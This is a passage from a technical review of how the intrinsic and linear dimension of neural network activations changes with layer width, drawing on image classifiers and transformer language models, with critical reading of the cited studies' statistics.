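The output layer sums contributions from all the neurons, so it averages over the clones. Suppose the correct class outscores the next-best class by 1 on average for some photograph, but each clone adds independent noise (errors that differ between images and between neurons) with a standard deviation of 1. A single clone would misclassify the photograph 16% of the time. Averaging four clones halves the noise and cuts the error rate to about 2%, and averaging ten cuts it to below 0.1%. Accuracy improves even though the network has learned no new feature of the images.

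The inverse-square-root law is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. Averaging makes the noise in the scores fall at that rate, but the classification error can fall faster because noise near the boundary between two classes corrects some mistakes as well as causing others. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier networks whose error fell in proportion to 1/width, and suggest that the difference may be because those networks were trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

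Independent noise would affect the participation ratio and the entropy rank differently. In a hypothetical layer where ten equally strong shared directions hold 90% of the variance and noise spreads the other 10% evenly over all the neurons, the participation ratio is about 12 at any large width, while the entropy rank rises from about 20 at 512 neurons to 25 at 4,096. The entropy rank grows as the width to the power 0.1, and in this simple model that exponent equals the share of the variance that is noise. Pure copying could therefore produce slow growth of the entropy rank, but it could produce growth in proportion to width only if nearly all the variance were noise.

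### When a wide layer does not repeat itself

The clones appeared only under certain training conditions. When Doimo and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the error of random subsets did not follow the inverse-square-root law, and the prediction errors stayed correlated throughout training. With weight decay, those correlations fell until about epoch 160, when the full network first classified every training image correctly. Over the next 20 epochs, the larger subsets also reached zero training error, and the error on new images fell slightly.

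The network must also be able to fit its training set, which depends on more than the last layer. In a narrow CIFAR-10 network, widening only the last hidden layer did not reduce the error. Widening the layers before it produced redundancy even when the last layer's width stayed the same.

ImageNet was too difficult for any of the tested networks to develop redundant neurons. The widest was a ResNet-50 with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, four times the usual number, and it still misclassified about 8% of its training images. A random half of those neurons could not reproduce the other half, and the correlations between the errors did not fall during training. The critical width therefore depends on the task, and even a layer of 8,192 neurons may have no redundancy. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) attributes redundancy to the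 low dimension of the representation compared with the number of neurons. But 8,192 is also far above any intrinsic dimension estimated for ImageNet classifiers, so a low dimension isn't enough to guarantee redundancy.

The critical sizes in the table support the same point, since they are 8 to 25 times the intrinsic dimension. Twelve coordinates may be enough to locate a photograph within the set of activations, but if that set bends through many directions, a linear output layer needs many more than 12 neurons to separate the classes.

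### Narrowing a layer

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* narrowed the third hidden layer of a small network from 100 neurons to 10. The layer's dimension, estimated with the Levina-Bickel method, fell gradually as the layer narrowed. The networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs according to the main text, but MNIST digits according to the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because it lists 784 network inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image.

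The paper shows the dimensions only in a graph, and it reports the gap between the loss on new images and the loss on training images, not the accuracy. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a rough idea of what accuracy to expect. Its MNIST networks, which have two hidden layers of equal width, scored 95.3% with 32 neurons per layer, 96.7% with 64, 97.0% with 96 and 96.9% with 160. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences above 64 neurons may be due to chance.

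The width at which the layer becomes too narrow for the data is unclear. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites estimates of 7 to 13 for the intrinsic dimension of MNIST. According to *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), several neighbour-based methods give values between 13 and 31 for individual digits. The images of one digit can't have a higher intrinsic dimension than the whole dataset, so at least some of these estimates are wrong. A layer of 10 neurons may well be too narrow, but a layer of 40 exceeds even the highest estimate.

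One explanation for the gradual fall in the estimate is that narrow random layers flatten the data, which can lower neighbour-based estimates before the true dimension has to fall. If the inputs have 12 dimensions, a random layer of 100 neurons stretches different directions by factors between about 0.5 and 1.5. With 30 neurons, the factors range from about 0.1 to 1.9. Training changes the weights, so these factors are only a guide to the trained networks.

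The gap between the two losses did not shrink steadily as the layer narrowed, so a lower dimension did not reliably help. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* attributes this to the layers after the bottleneck, which could amplify small changes more strongly when the bottleneck was narrow. The paper estimated this amplification by multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each later weight matrix, and the product rose most at the smallest widths. It calls the experiment causal evidence for a trade-off between dimension and amplification. But narrowing the layer changed both at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The product is also only an upper limit on the amplification and may be far above the real value.

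### What widening can add in a feed-forward layer

Language models don't meet the condition under which clones appeared. Several different words can follow the same text, so a model trained on a large collection of text cannot predict every next word correctly. So we should not expect the extra neurons of a language model to be complete copies.

The structure of a feed-forward layer limits what the extra neurons can add. Suppose the layer expands the 768 coordinates of a residual stream to a hidden width of 3,072. Before the nonlinear function, each of the 3,072 values is a weighted sum of the same 768 numbers (plus a constant), so the values vary along at most 768 linear directions. The nonlinear function can bend the set of activations into many more directions, but by the Lipschitz theorem it can't raise their intrinsic dimension above that of the layer's input vectors. The theorem's difficulty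 with attention doesn't arise here, because a feed-forward layer handles each token separately.

Once a feed-forward layer is wide enough to preserve its input, widening it further can raise only the linear dimension, which is the one Jha and Reagen measured.

### Two growth rates in small LLaMA-style models

Jha and Reagen trained language models of three sizes from scratch on web text, using the design of Meta's LLaMA models. The residual stream has 512 coordinates in the 70M model and 768 in the other two. The sizes are nominal, because the number of parameters changes with the feed-forward width, which Jha and Reagen set to eight values between 1 and 8 times the width of the residual stream. They computed the participation ratio and the entropy rank of the feed-forward activations in each layer and took the median over layers.

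Each cell below gives the participation ratio, then the entropy rank, for six of the eight widths.

| Model | 1× | 2.67× | 4× | 6× | 7× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 11; 112 | 14; 271 | 13; 338 | 11; 344 | 48; 955 | 46; 975 |
| 130M | 14; 135 | 32; 525 | 25; 582 | 31; 964 | 76; 1,521 | 53; 1,257 |
| 250M | 20; 221 | 26; 514 | 29; 717 | 23; 764 | 66; 1,593 | 80; 1,777 |

They then fitted a power law to each measure.

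| Model | Exponent for entropy rank | Exponent for participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 |

Jha and Reagen call this an asymmetric scaling law and interpret it as "tail-first growth", in which widening mostly adds directions with little variance while the few dominant directions saturate early. They suggest this may help explain why feed-forward layers are usually only 2.67 to 4 times as wide as the residual stream.

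The participation-ratio exponents are too uncertain to establish saturation. All three intervals include 1 (growth in proportion to width), and two also include 0 (no growth). In the 70M model, the participation ratio is 11 both at the narrowest width and at six times that width, then jumps to 48 when the layer widens by another sixth. Without the two widest networks, the fitted exponent would be about −0.1. A smooth law describes these numbers poorly, and with only one network per width, the jump could come from the width or from that particular training run.

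The entropy rank seems to grow faster with width than the participation ratio, and this difference is better supported than either measure's exponent. A network with an unusually high participation ratio tends to have an unusually high entropy rank too, so dividing the entropy rank by the participation ratio removes some of the noise. A power law fitted to this quotient has exponents of 0.44 ± 0.33, 0.46 ± 0.23 and 0.47 ± 0.33 for the three sizes. However, the quotient doesn't rise steadily: in all three sizes it peaks at 31 to 33 when the width is 6× and falls to between 21 and 24 at 8×.

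The advice about width also fits the data poorly. It relies on the "effective dimension", which is based on the harmonic mean of the two utilisations. Between 4× and 8×, this measure rises from 24 to 86 in the 70M model, from 47 to 101 in the 130M model, and from 56 to 153 in the 250M model. It should level off beyond 4× if returns diminished there.

### Does width mainly add weak directions?

The different growth rates alone can't settle this, because a power-law spectrum with a fixed decay exponent would also produce them. Jha and Reagen report that LLaMA activations typically have decay exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3. The table compares what such a spectrum would produce with their measurements of the 130M model, whose feed-forward width they varied from 768 to 6,144 neurons.

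| Spectrum | Entropy rank | Growth exponent | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, 130M model | 135 → 1,257 | 1.07 | 14 → 53 |
| Decay exponent 1.1 | 98 → 265 | 0.48 | 20 → 28 |
| Decay exponent 1.2 | 62 → 127 | 0.34 | 13 → 16 |
| Decay exponent 1.3 | 40 → 64 | 0.23 | 9 → 10 |

At 6,144 neurons, even the slowest reported decay gives an entropy rank less than a quarter of the measured one. An exponent of about 0.87 would match it, but would give a participation ratio of about 140 instead of the measured 53. The comparison is approximate because the measured values are medians over layers, and the two medians may come from different layers. But the mismatch is large enough to rule out a single power law with the reported decay. The real spectra probably have a few strong directions followed by a long tail that falls slowly.

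That seems to favour tail-first growth, but the weak directions may together hold most of the variance. Suppose that one direction holds 20% of the variance and the layer spreads the other 80% evenly over all its remaining directions. As the width goes from 768 to 6,144, the participation ratio stays at about 25, while the entropy rank rises from 335 to 1,770. A reader who saw only the participation ratio would wrongly conclude that the layer had stopped using its extra neurons, even though the directions they add share equally in that 80%.

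A single dominant direction like this could come from one outlying token. Jha and Reagen included all the tokens of a batch in the covariance, so their results could change if they left out tokens with extreme activations. They didn't report testing this.

Whether the model needs the weak directions is a separate question. The paper's perplexity figures suggest that extra width is useful even when the participation ratio barely changes. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. In the 70M model, perplexity fell from 38.6 at 1× to 31.1 at 6×, although the participation ratio was 11 at both widths. In the 250M model, it fell from 26.7 to 22.5 while the participation ratio rose from 20 to 23.

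The wider models also have more parameters, so this doesn't prove that the weak directions caused the improvement. A direct test would remove those directions from feed-forward layers that differ only in width and measure how much worse the predictions get at each width. The OLMo-2-7B experiment described earlier, where the model failed with only its strongest directions, did not vary the width.

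### Where the normalisation goes

Where a transformer applies normalisation also affects the spectrum. The models above use Pre-LN, which normalises the input to each attention or feed-forward step. Post-LN normalises after the step's output is added to the residual stream, and Mix-LN uses Pre-LN in some layers and Post-LN in others.

| Arrangement | Exponents for entropy rank | Exponents for participation ratio |
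|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 0.87 to 1.07 | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Post-LN | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Mix-LN | 0.97 to 1.10 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

Jha and Reagen conclude that Post-LN suppresses weak directions and that Mix-LN improves the growth of the dominant ones. The intervals around these exponents range from ±0.26 to ±0.78, much wider than the differences between arrangements, so the ranking could easily change with new training runs.

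Post-LN caused training to fail in the 250M model when the feed-forward layer was at least 2.67 times as wide as the residual stream. Perplexity rose from 27.1 at 1× to over 1,400 at 2.67×, and nearly all the variance collapsed into one or two directions. Constraining the feed-forward weights with weight normalisation prevented the collapse, and perplexity then improved with width, from 28.9 at 1× to 24.3 at 4×. A very low participation ratio can therefore be a sign that training has gone wrong, even if moderate differences are hard to interpret.

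### A different architecture gives a different law

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) repeated the width experiment on GPT-2, an older design, and obtained a very different result. They trained the model on Python code. It has a residual stream of 768 coordinates and about 125 million parameters at its standard width. The feed-forward widths cover the same range as in the LLaMA-style 130M model. The table gives the median participation ratio over the 12 layers.

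| Feed-forward width | Pre-LN | Mix-LN | Post-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 292 | 137 | 95 |
| 1,536 | 573 | 184 | 142 |
| 3,072 | 1,002 | 274 | 240 |
| 4,608 | 1,562 | 159 | 91 |
| 6,144 | 1,822 | 233 | 71 |

With Pre-LN, the participation ratio grows almost in proportion to width. A power law fitted to all eight widths has an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.07, and utilisation falls only from 38% to 30%. The dominant directions show no sign of saturating early. At 6,144 neurons, the participation ratio is 34 times that of the LLaMA-style model at the same width.

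The ranking of the normalisation arrangements also changes between models. In the LLaMA-style models, Mix-LN has slightly higher participation-ratio exponents than Pre-LN. In GPT-2, the participation ratio shows no clear growth with width under Mix-LN, and it falls after 3,072 neurons under Post-LN. Neither result supports a general rule about normalisation.

The two sets of models differ in their training text, context length and feed-forward design, so we can't tell which difference matters most. One candidate is the gating in LLaMA's feed-forward layers, which multiply two functions of the input. When both are large for the same token, their product is very large, and a few such tokens could dominate the covariance and lower the participation ratio. Jha and Reagen also found that the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, changes the participation ratio at a fixed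 width. In a larger GPT-2, Muon gave higher participation ratios in the middle layers than the more common AdamW did.

At 6,144 neurons, the Pre-LN value of 1,822 is more than twice the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. The intrinsic dimension of those activations can't exceed 768, so much of their spread must come from the curvature of the surface they lie on. Widening this layer gives the next set of weights more linear directions to combine, which could make complicated functions of the input easier to compute, but it doesn't increase the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations.

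The exact values depend on which tokens the researchers include. For a standard GPT-2, using a random half of the tokens in each batch changed the participation ratio by 30%, and using a tenth changed it by 10%. If sample size were the only problem, the smaller sample should have given the larger error. This could be another sign that a few unusual tokens have a strong influence. These changes are too small to explain a sixfold rise with width, but they are a reason to distrust small differences between neighbouring widths.

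Jha and Reagen report a correlation of −1.00, after rounding, between participation ratio and perplexity across the eight GPT-2 widths. Wider models have both lower perplexity and more directions, so a strong correlation across widths is almost inevitable, whether or not the extra directions cause the improvement. Comparisons at a fixed width are more informative. When they removed the normalisation steps from GPT-2 and constrained its feed-forward weights in different ways, one constraint produced a participation ratio above 600 and another about 200. The model with the lower participation ratio also had the lower perplexity, 3.00 against 3.12.

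## Do wider language models use more dimensions?

The residual streams of wider language models have roughly the same estimated dimension as those of narrower ones, even when the width more than doubles. Most of this evidence comes from published models that also differ in depth and training, or from small sets of prompts, which limit what a study can detect. A controlled experiment on very small transformers gave a similar result. The alignment dimension rises with width, but it measures how consistent the loss gradients are and doesn't count directions.

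### Published models of different widths

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) compared a small and a large model from each of three families. Mabrok ran the models on passages from Wikipedia and recorded the residual stream at every token position, which gave about 1,800 vectors per layer. Each peak below is the highest estimate of intrinsic dimension in any layer after the input.

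| Model | Width | Layers | TwoNN, peak | Levina-Bickel, peak | Levina-Bickel, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 48 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 12 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

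The TwoNN peak falls from about 2.5% of the width in the small models to about 1% in the large ones. If the dimension had grown in proportion to width, the peaks of the three larger models would be between 40 and 58. TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions that high, which would make the growth look smaller but is unlikely to hide it.

The dimension may still rise slightly. In all three families the larger model has the higher peak, by 2% to 7% with TwoNN and by 10% to 17% with the Levina-Bickel estimator. With 1,800 points, TwoNN's standard error is about 2.4% of each estimate, so chance could produce most of the TwoNN differences. The larger models also have more layers, and the highest of 48 noisy estimates tends to exceed the highest of 12 even if nothing else has changed. In the final layer, the estimate rises with size in GPT-2 and falls in OPT and Pythia.

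The models in each pair differ in more than width. The larger one also has 1.3 to 4 times as many layers and 6 to 12 times as many parameters, and it predicts text better. The dimension could therefore stay nearly constant because two effects cancel, such as width raising it and better training lowering it. Comparisons between families are even harder to interpret, because the training text, hyperparameters and tokenizers also differ.

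Other comparisons of published models also show little or no growth. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026), Cheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that the intrinsic dimension of three OPT models was around 10 and did not change significantly as the width went from 1,024 to 4,096. Mabrok's TwoNN peak for one of those models, OPT-1.3B, is 20.9, so the two studies agree on the trend but differ by about a factor of two on the value.

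*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* examined 28 models on multiple-choice questions. The larger models tended to reach their peak dimension in an earlier layer and end with a lower dimension. Mabrok's final-layer estimates fit the second finding for OPT and Pythia but contradict it for GPT-2.

Osman and colleagues' study of repeated words included four Pythia models, from 410 million parameters (a width of 1,024) to 12 billion (a width of 5,120). All four followed the counting rule described earlier, which depends only on how many neighbours the estimator uses and how often each word occurs. If both are the same for two models, their estimates should switch at the same point, whatever their widths. The dimensions themselves could still differ, and the paper shows them only in graphs.

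### Why estimates for GPT-2 small disagree

Published estimates of intrinsic dimension for the smallest GPT-2 range from about 7 to more than 90, although its width is always 768. That spread is far larger than any difference in estimated dimension between models of different widths in the previous table.

| Study | Vectors measured | Number | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | Last tokens of separate texts, final layer | 10,000 | more than 90 |
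| Sharma and Kaplan | All tokens of one passage | 1,024 | about 7 |
| Mabrok | All tokens of several passages, peak layer | about 1,800 | 19 (TwoNN) |
| Mabrok | All tokens of several passages, final layer | about 1,800 | 11 (Levina-Bickel) |

The choice of tokens probably matters most. Tokens from one passage share a subject, a style and much of their preceding text, so the model's representation of these things hardly varies between them, whereas it varies between tokens from separate texts. Mabrok's sample falls between these two cases. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so the 1,800 vectors must come from at least two passages, but many tokens will still have their nearest neighbours in their own passage. A final-layer estimate of 11, much closer to 7 than to 90, is therefore reasonable.

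The estimate can differ by another factor of two between layers. In Mabrok's data, the Levina-Bickel estimate for GPT-2 small falls from a peak of 23 to 11 in the final layer. Sharma and Kaplan's estimates from separate texts were roughly constant after the first layer, so the effect of the layer may depend on the inputs.

Sample size probably explains little of the difference between the estimates. In a set with 90 dimensions, the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as the number of points to the power −1/90. Using 10,000 points instead of 1,800 therefore reduces that distance by only about 2%, and the estimate should change only modestly. Running TwoNN again on 1,800 of the 10,000 separate texts, chosen at random, would test this. If the estimate stayed far above 19, the choice of tokens would be the main cause.

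*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* measures activations at the last token of multiple-choice prompts. The prompts follow a template, so this token is typically the same, and the differences between the vectors come almost entirely from what attention has copied from the question and the options. The paper also measures the feed-forward output separately from the residual stream and finds that its dimension peaks more sharply. Two papers could therefore report different dimensions for the same layer of the same model just because they recorded different vectors.

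Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be reliably compared across widths only within a single study that measures every model the same way. Comparing a narrow model's value from one paper with a wide model's value from another could produce almost any trend.

### Variation around the prediction

A language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of its last residual-stream vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the largest dot product is the prediction. Guda calls the predicted token's stored vector the prediction direction, and asks whether wider models have more dimensions of variation close to it.

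For each prompt, Guda took the last token's vector in a given layer and removed the part along the prediction direction. Guda then found the directions in which the remaining vectors differed most between prompts, and kept as many of them as the set's participation ratio, rounded to a whole number. These directions form the first group. Repeating the step on what was left gave a second group, and the other directions, which number in the thousands, form the remainder.

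It is safer to treat the first two groups as the strongest directions of variation between prompts. Guda describes them as close to the prediction, but the procedure selects them by variance after removing the prediction direction itself.

The study covered 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths from 2,880 to 8,192. The table gives participation ratios, averaged over five depths, for pairs of instruction-tuned models from the same family.

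| Models | Width | First group | Second group | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B → 27B | 3,584 → 4,608 | 4.7 → 3.8 | 9.0 → 7.6 | 34.0 → 33.0 |
| Llama 8B → 70B | 4,096 → 8,192 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 9.8 → 9.5 | 40.0 → 36.0 |
| Qwen 14B → 72B | 5,120 → 8,192 | 3.7 → 4.3 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 45.7 → 42.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B → 120B | 2,880 → 2,880 | 2.3 → 3.2 | 11.8 → 12.5 | 48.2 → 64.7 |

Doubling the width in the Llama pair raises none of the three values. The largest change in the table is between the two GPT-OSS models, which have the same width. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. Among the ten instruction-tuned models, the three mixture-of-experts models have the highest remainder values. The remainder for the other seven is between 33 and 46, with no visible trend. Architecture seems to affect this measure more than width does.

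Guda also reports no significant correlation between width and the first group's participation ratio across the ten models (r = 0.27). This is weak evidence because, with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The paired comparisons are more convincing because both models in each pair come from the same family.

How much these values can reveal depends on the prompts. There were only 224 of them, so no participation ratio could exceed 223 at any width. That cap would not hide a large change at the observed level. By the rule for finite samples, a true value that rose from 50 to 100 would still raise the measured value from about 41 to 69. (The rule is only approximate here, because it assumes independent prompts.)

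The design of the prompts is a tighter constraint. There are 14 questions, each worded in 16 ways by combining four two-way choices, such as whether to include a distracting preamble. If each choice shifted the vector by a fixed amount, whatever the question, all the variation in wording would lie in four directions, and the differences between questions would add at most 13 more. The measured averages are 4.0 for the first group and 10.5 for the second. Guda describes the first group as tracking the wording and the second as tracking the question. A wide model could have many more directions for other kinds of text, and these prompts would not reveal them.

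More varied prompts raised the first group's participation ratio. On 96 openings for short narratives, it averaged 13.6 and ranged from 5.9 to 23.4, but again did not rise with width. Guda concludes that the demands of the prompts set the dimension, and that extra width adds room without adding active directions "anywhere" in the residual stream. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second would need evidence from thousands of varied texts, because 96 prompts can show only how the models distinguish those 96.

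Guda also disrupted the three parts of the residual stream while the models were generating text. Disrupting the first group changed the output immediately and often changed the kind of task the model appeared to be doing. Disrupting the second group changed the output only several tokens later, and the output kept its original framing. The remainder has little variance in each direction and little direct influence on the next token, but the models depended on it at every step.

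Like the earlier experiment on OLMo-2-7B, this shows that a participation ratio does not measure how many directions a model needs. The question about width remains partly open, because the remainder contains thousands of directions and disrupting them all at once does not show how many matter. A model with 8,192 coordinates could rely on twice as many weak directions as one with 4,096 and still have the same participation ratio.

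### A task whose dimension is known

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process they designed. Because they knew the process exactly, they could calculate how many dimensions an ideal predictor would need, which is impossible for natural text.

The process consists of three simulated agents playing a version of the game telephone, in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. An agent is in one of three hidden states and has one of three possible outputs waiting to be sent, so there are nine combinations. An observer who sees only the past outputs can't know which combination holds, but can work out a probability for each. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, and it contains everything in the past outputs that helps predict future ones. The nine probabilities add up to 1, so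 eight numbers determine them.

An observer needs 3 × 8 = 24 numbers to track the three agents separately, but 9³ − 1 = 728 to store a probability for every joint combination. Separate tracking loses no information here, because each joint probability is the product of the three agents' separate probabilities.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained four-layer networks with residual streams of 60, 120 or 240 dimensions, widening the attention heads and feed-forward layers to match. They trained five networks at each of the two smaller widths and three at the largest. They defined "effective rank" as the number of principal components needed to explain 80% or 95% of the variance in the final layer. Five components explained 80% in every network, and the number needed for 95% stayed nearly constant across widths.

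The networks evidently track the agents separately. At the 95% threshold, representing the exact belief states jointly would take 19 components, about two and a half times as many as the networks used. Representing them separately takes the number the networks used, give or take one. The process therefore explains the dimension better than the width does. All three widths are above 24, so the experiment covers only networks that are already wide enough.

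Another experiment in the paper helps show how sensitive these counts are. For a different process with two agents, Ehrlich and colleagues kept the width at 120 and hid one agent's outputs from the network. Prediction then requires more dimensions, because an observer who misses those outputs can no longer treat the agents separately. The exact belief states need about 22 components instead of 8 to capture 95% of their variance. The networks' count rose in all ten comparisons, from 16 on average to 27 or 28.

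The 80% count rose only from 5.8 to 6.2 or 6.4. The identical counts of five in the width experiment are therefore weaker evidence than they look, since the 80% threshold can miss a large change. It is more informative that the 95% count stayed steady, though that count also includes variation unrelated to the belief states, as the 16 components for an 8-dimensional belief show. Ehrlich and colleagues also note that variance-based counts can't detect features stored in superposition (along overlapping directions).

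This is better evidence about width than any comparison of published models, because the data, depth and training procedure were the same throughout. But the process is simple enough for a small transformer to predict almost perfectly, so a wider one has little left to learn. A wider language model, by contrast, predicts text better, so it may represent distinctions that a narrower one does not, and those could add dimensions even if width alone does not.

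### Noise tolerance and the alignment dimension

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) measured how much random noise they could add to an activation vector and still reconstruct the input from it. In vision models, layers with more neurons generally tolerated more noise. In the language models BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, noise tolerance did not vary systematically with width. High tolerance is a sign of redundancy, since many different vectors lead back to the same input. But tolerance describes the space around a single input's vector, whereas intrinsic dimension describes how the vectors of different inputs are arranged.

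Dimension grows most clearly with width in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies what happens when a developer enlarges a trained network by inserting a new block. The developer can use the training data to estimate a direction in which shifting the activations lowers the loss, and the paper examines whether the same shift also helps on new data.

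For each example, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each coordinate. Let μ be the average gradient over all examples and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients. The effective alignment dimension is the smaller of two ratios:

|μ|⁴ / (μᵀΣμ) and |μ|⁴ / tr(Σ²).

The first compares the average gradient with the noise along its own direction. The second compares it with the noise in all directions, because tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ. Both are signal-to-noise ratios. If d is the smaller one, M the number of training examples and K the number of test examples, then the chance that the two sets' average gradients have a dot product of zero or less is at most

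1 / (1 + n·d), where n = MK / (M + K + 1).

Zhang and colleagues trained 32-layer LLaMA-style transformers at six widths from 512 to 3,072, with eight random seeds per width, and measured the gradients in the final block. The alignment dimension rose from about 3 to 4 at the smallest widths to about 9 to 10 at the largest, growing roughly as the 0.6 power of the width. The share of opposed gradients fell from 28.5% to 22.7% with one sequence in each set, and from 5.2% to 1.4% with four.

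The trend also held in other networks. In three six-layer Pythia models, the alignment dimension rose from about 3 at a width of 128 to about 14 at 512. It rose with width in an image classifier too, although the gain was smaller between the two widest versions.

The alignment dimension does not count dimensions. For example, if a layer has a single neuron, its activations have at most one dimension. But if that neuron's gradient has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, the first ratio is 10,000/100 = 100 and the second is 10,000, so the alignment dimension is 100.

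Both ratios can rise with width for at least two reasons. The average gradient can become stronger while the noise stays the same, which requires no new directions. Alternatively, the total noise can stay the same but spread evenly over more directions, in which case both ratios rise in proportion to the number of directions. Zhang and colleagues found that the average gradient did become stronger in wider models, so the first reason probably explains at least part of the rise. The second would mean that the gradients vary in more directions, but the activations need not vary in those directions.

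The alignment dimension can therefore rise while the intrinsic dimension stays constant. A rise suggests that in a wider network, a change that helps on a few examples is more likely to help on others.

The same 48 LLaMA-style networks would be well suited to measuring the dimension of the activations directly, since they share their depth, training text and number of training tokens, and there are eight at each width. One could run TwoNN, Gride and the participation ratio on the last tokens of several thousand separate texts and compare the differences between widths with the differences between seeds. The networks also share their optimisation settings, so a convincing test would repeat the series with learning rates adjusted for width.

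## What does a dimension say about what a model has learned?

A dimension estimate measures how complicated a set of activations is, but not which features of the input the network represents, or how many. In image classifiers, a lower estimate in the last hidden layer usually goes with higher accuracy, but in language models the link is weak and varies between tasks.

### Dimension and accuracy in image classifiers

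Ansuini and colleagues compared their 14 ImageNet classifiers by top-5 error, the share of new images whose correct label is not among the network's five highest-ranked labels. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of each network's last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images drawn from all categories. Networks with lower estimates tended to make fewer errors. The correlation between dimension and error was 0.94 across the 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

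If the correlation between dimension and error held generally, researchers could rank networks without test images. But the deeper ResNets have both lower dimension and lower error, so anything else that changes steadily with depth would correlate with error about as strongly.

The paper's two controls look at how dimension changes from layer to layer, so they don't test this correlation. One is the untrained VGG-16 described earlier. The other is a small network trained on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels. It memorised every training image but could only guess on new ones. Its estimated dimension rose through the second half of the network and almost reached 10, the highest value possible in an output layer of ten neurons. When the same network learned the correct labels, the estimate fell.

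A rise in dimension across the last layers may be a sign of memorisation, although the evidence comes from networks trained on shuffled labels, which are an extreme case. A rise during training is a weaker sign of memorisation. As a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the dimension of its last hidden layer fell early and then slowly rose again without much overfitting.

### When lower stops being better

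Brown and colleagues changed the dimension indirectly through regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages overfitting. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with many strengths of weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. Every network in the main comparison classified its training images perfectly. Stronger regularisation lowered the TwoNN estimate of the last layer's dimension, and networks with lower estimates tended to do better on new images.

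Past the best setting, the last-layer dimension kept falling, but accuracy fell too. The highest dimension estimate across the layers, which always came after the first block, dropped rapidly at the same point. Brown and colleagues suggest that a good classifier needs varied features early on and a simple representation at the end. Consistent with this, a network that gave every image the same vector would have a dimension of 0 and classify no better than chance.

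They also studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, learns to solve new ones. Sixteen two-layer transformers learned division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The last-layer dimension dropped when accuracy on new problems jumped. The lowest dimension estimated during training averaged 8.5 in the networks that grokked and 16.2 in those that didn't within 40,000 steps.

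The timing is better evidence than the two averages, because the networks differed in weight decay and in the amount of training data, and weight decay had already lowered the dimension in the image classifiers. Both settings stayed fixed within a single run. But the drop could still be a by-product of solving the task. A network that has solved it must give the same output for all problems with the same answer, and moving their vectors closer together would change the distances that TwoNN measures.

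### Weaker links in language models

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* looked for the same link in multiple-choice tests by correlating each model's accuracy with the estimated dimension of its last feed-forward output at the last token of the prompt. A negative value in the table means that models with lower dimension tended to be more accurate.

| Test | Six Llama models | All models above chance |
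|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| COLD (cause and effect) | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| AG News (news topics) | −0.71 | −0.28 |
| MMLU exam questions, STEM | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| MMLU, humanities | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| MMLU, other subjects | −0.44 | 0.06 |

The paper's text states that the correlation "disappears" in the larger group, but three of the nine tests still show a strong one. The correlations in the Llama column are very uncertain because they come from only six models. The strongest is −0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.97 to 0.22, and leaving out one model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) weakens it to −0.46.

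Two models can also have similar estimated dimensions but very different accuracy. On AG News, where guessing scores 25%, GPT-2 XL scored 29% with an estimated dimension of 21.0, and Mistral-7B scored 82% with an estimate of 20.1.

One likely reason for the difference from image classifiers is that those networks were trained for the task they were tested on. A language model's last vector has to work for predicting how any text continues, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on whether it follows the format.

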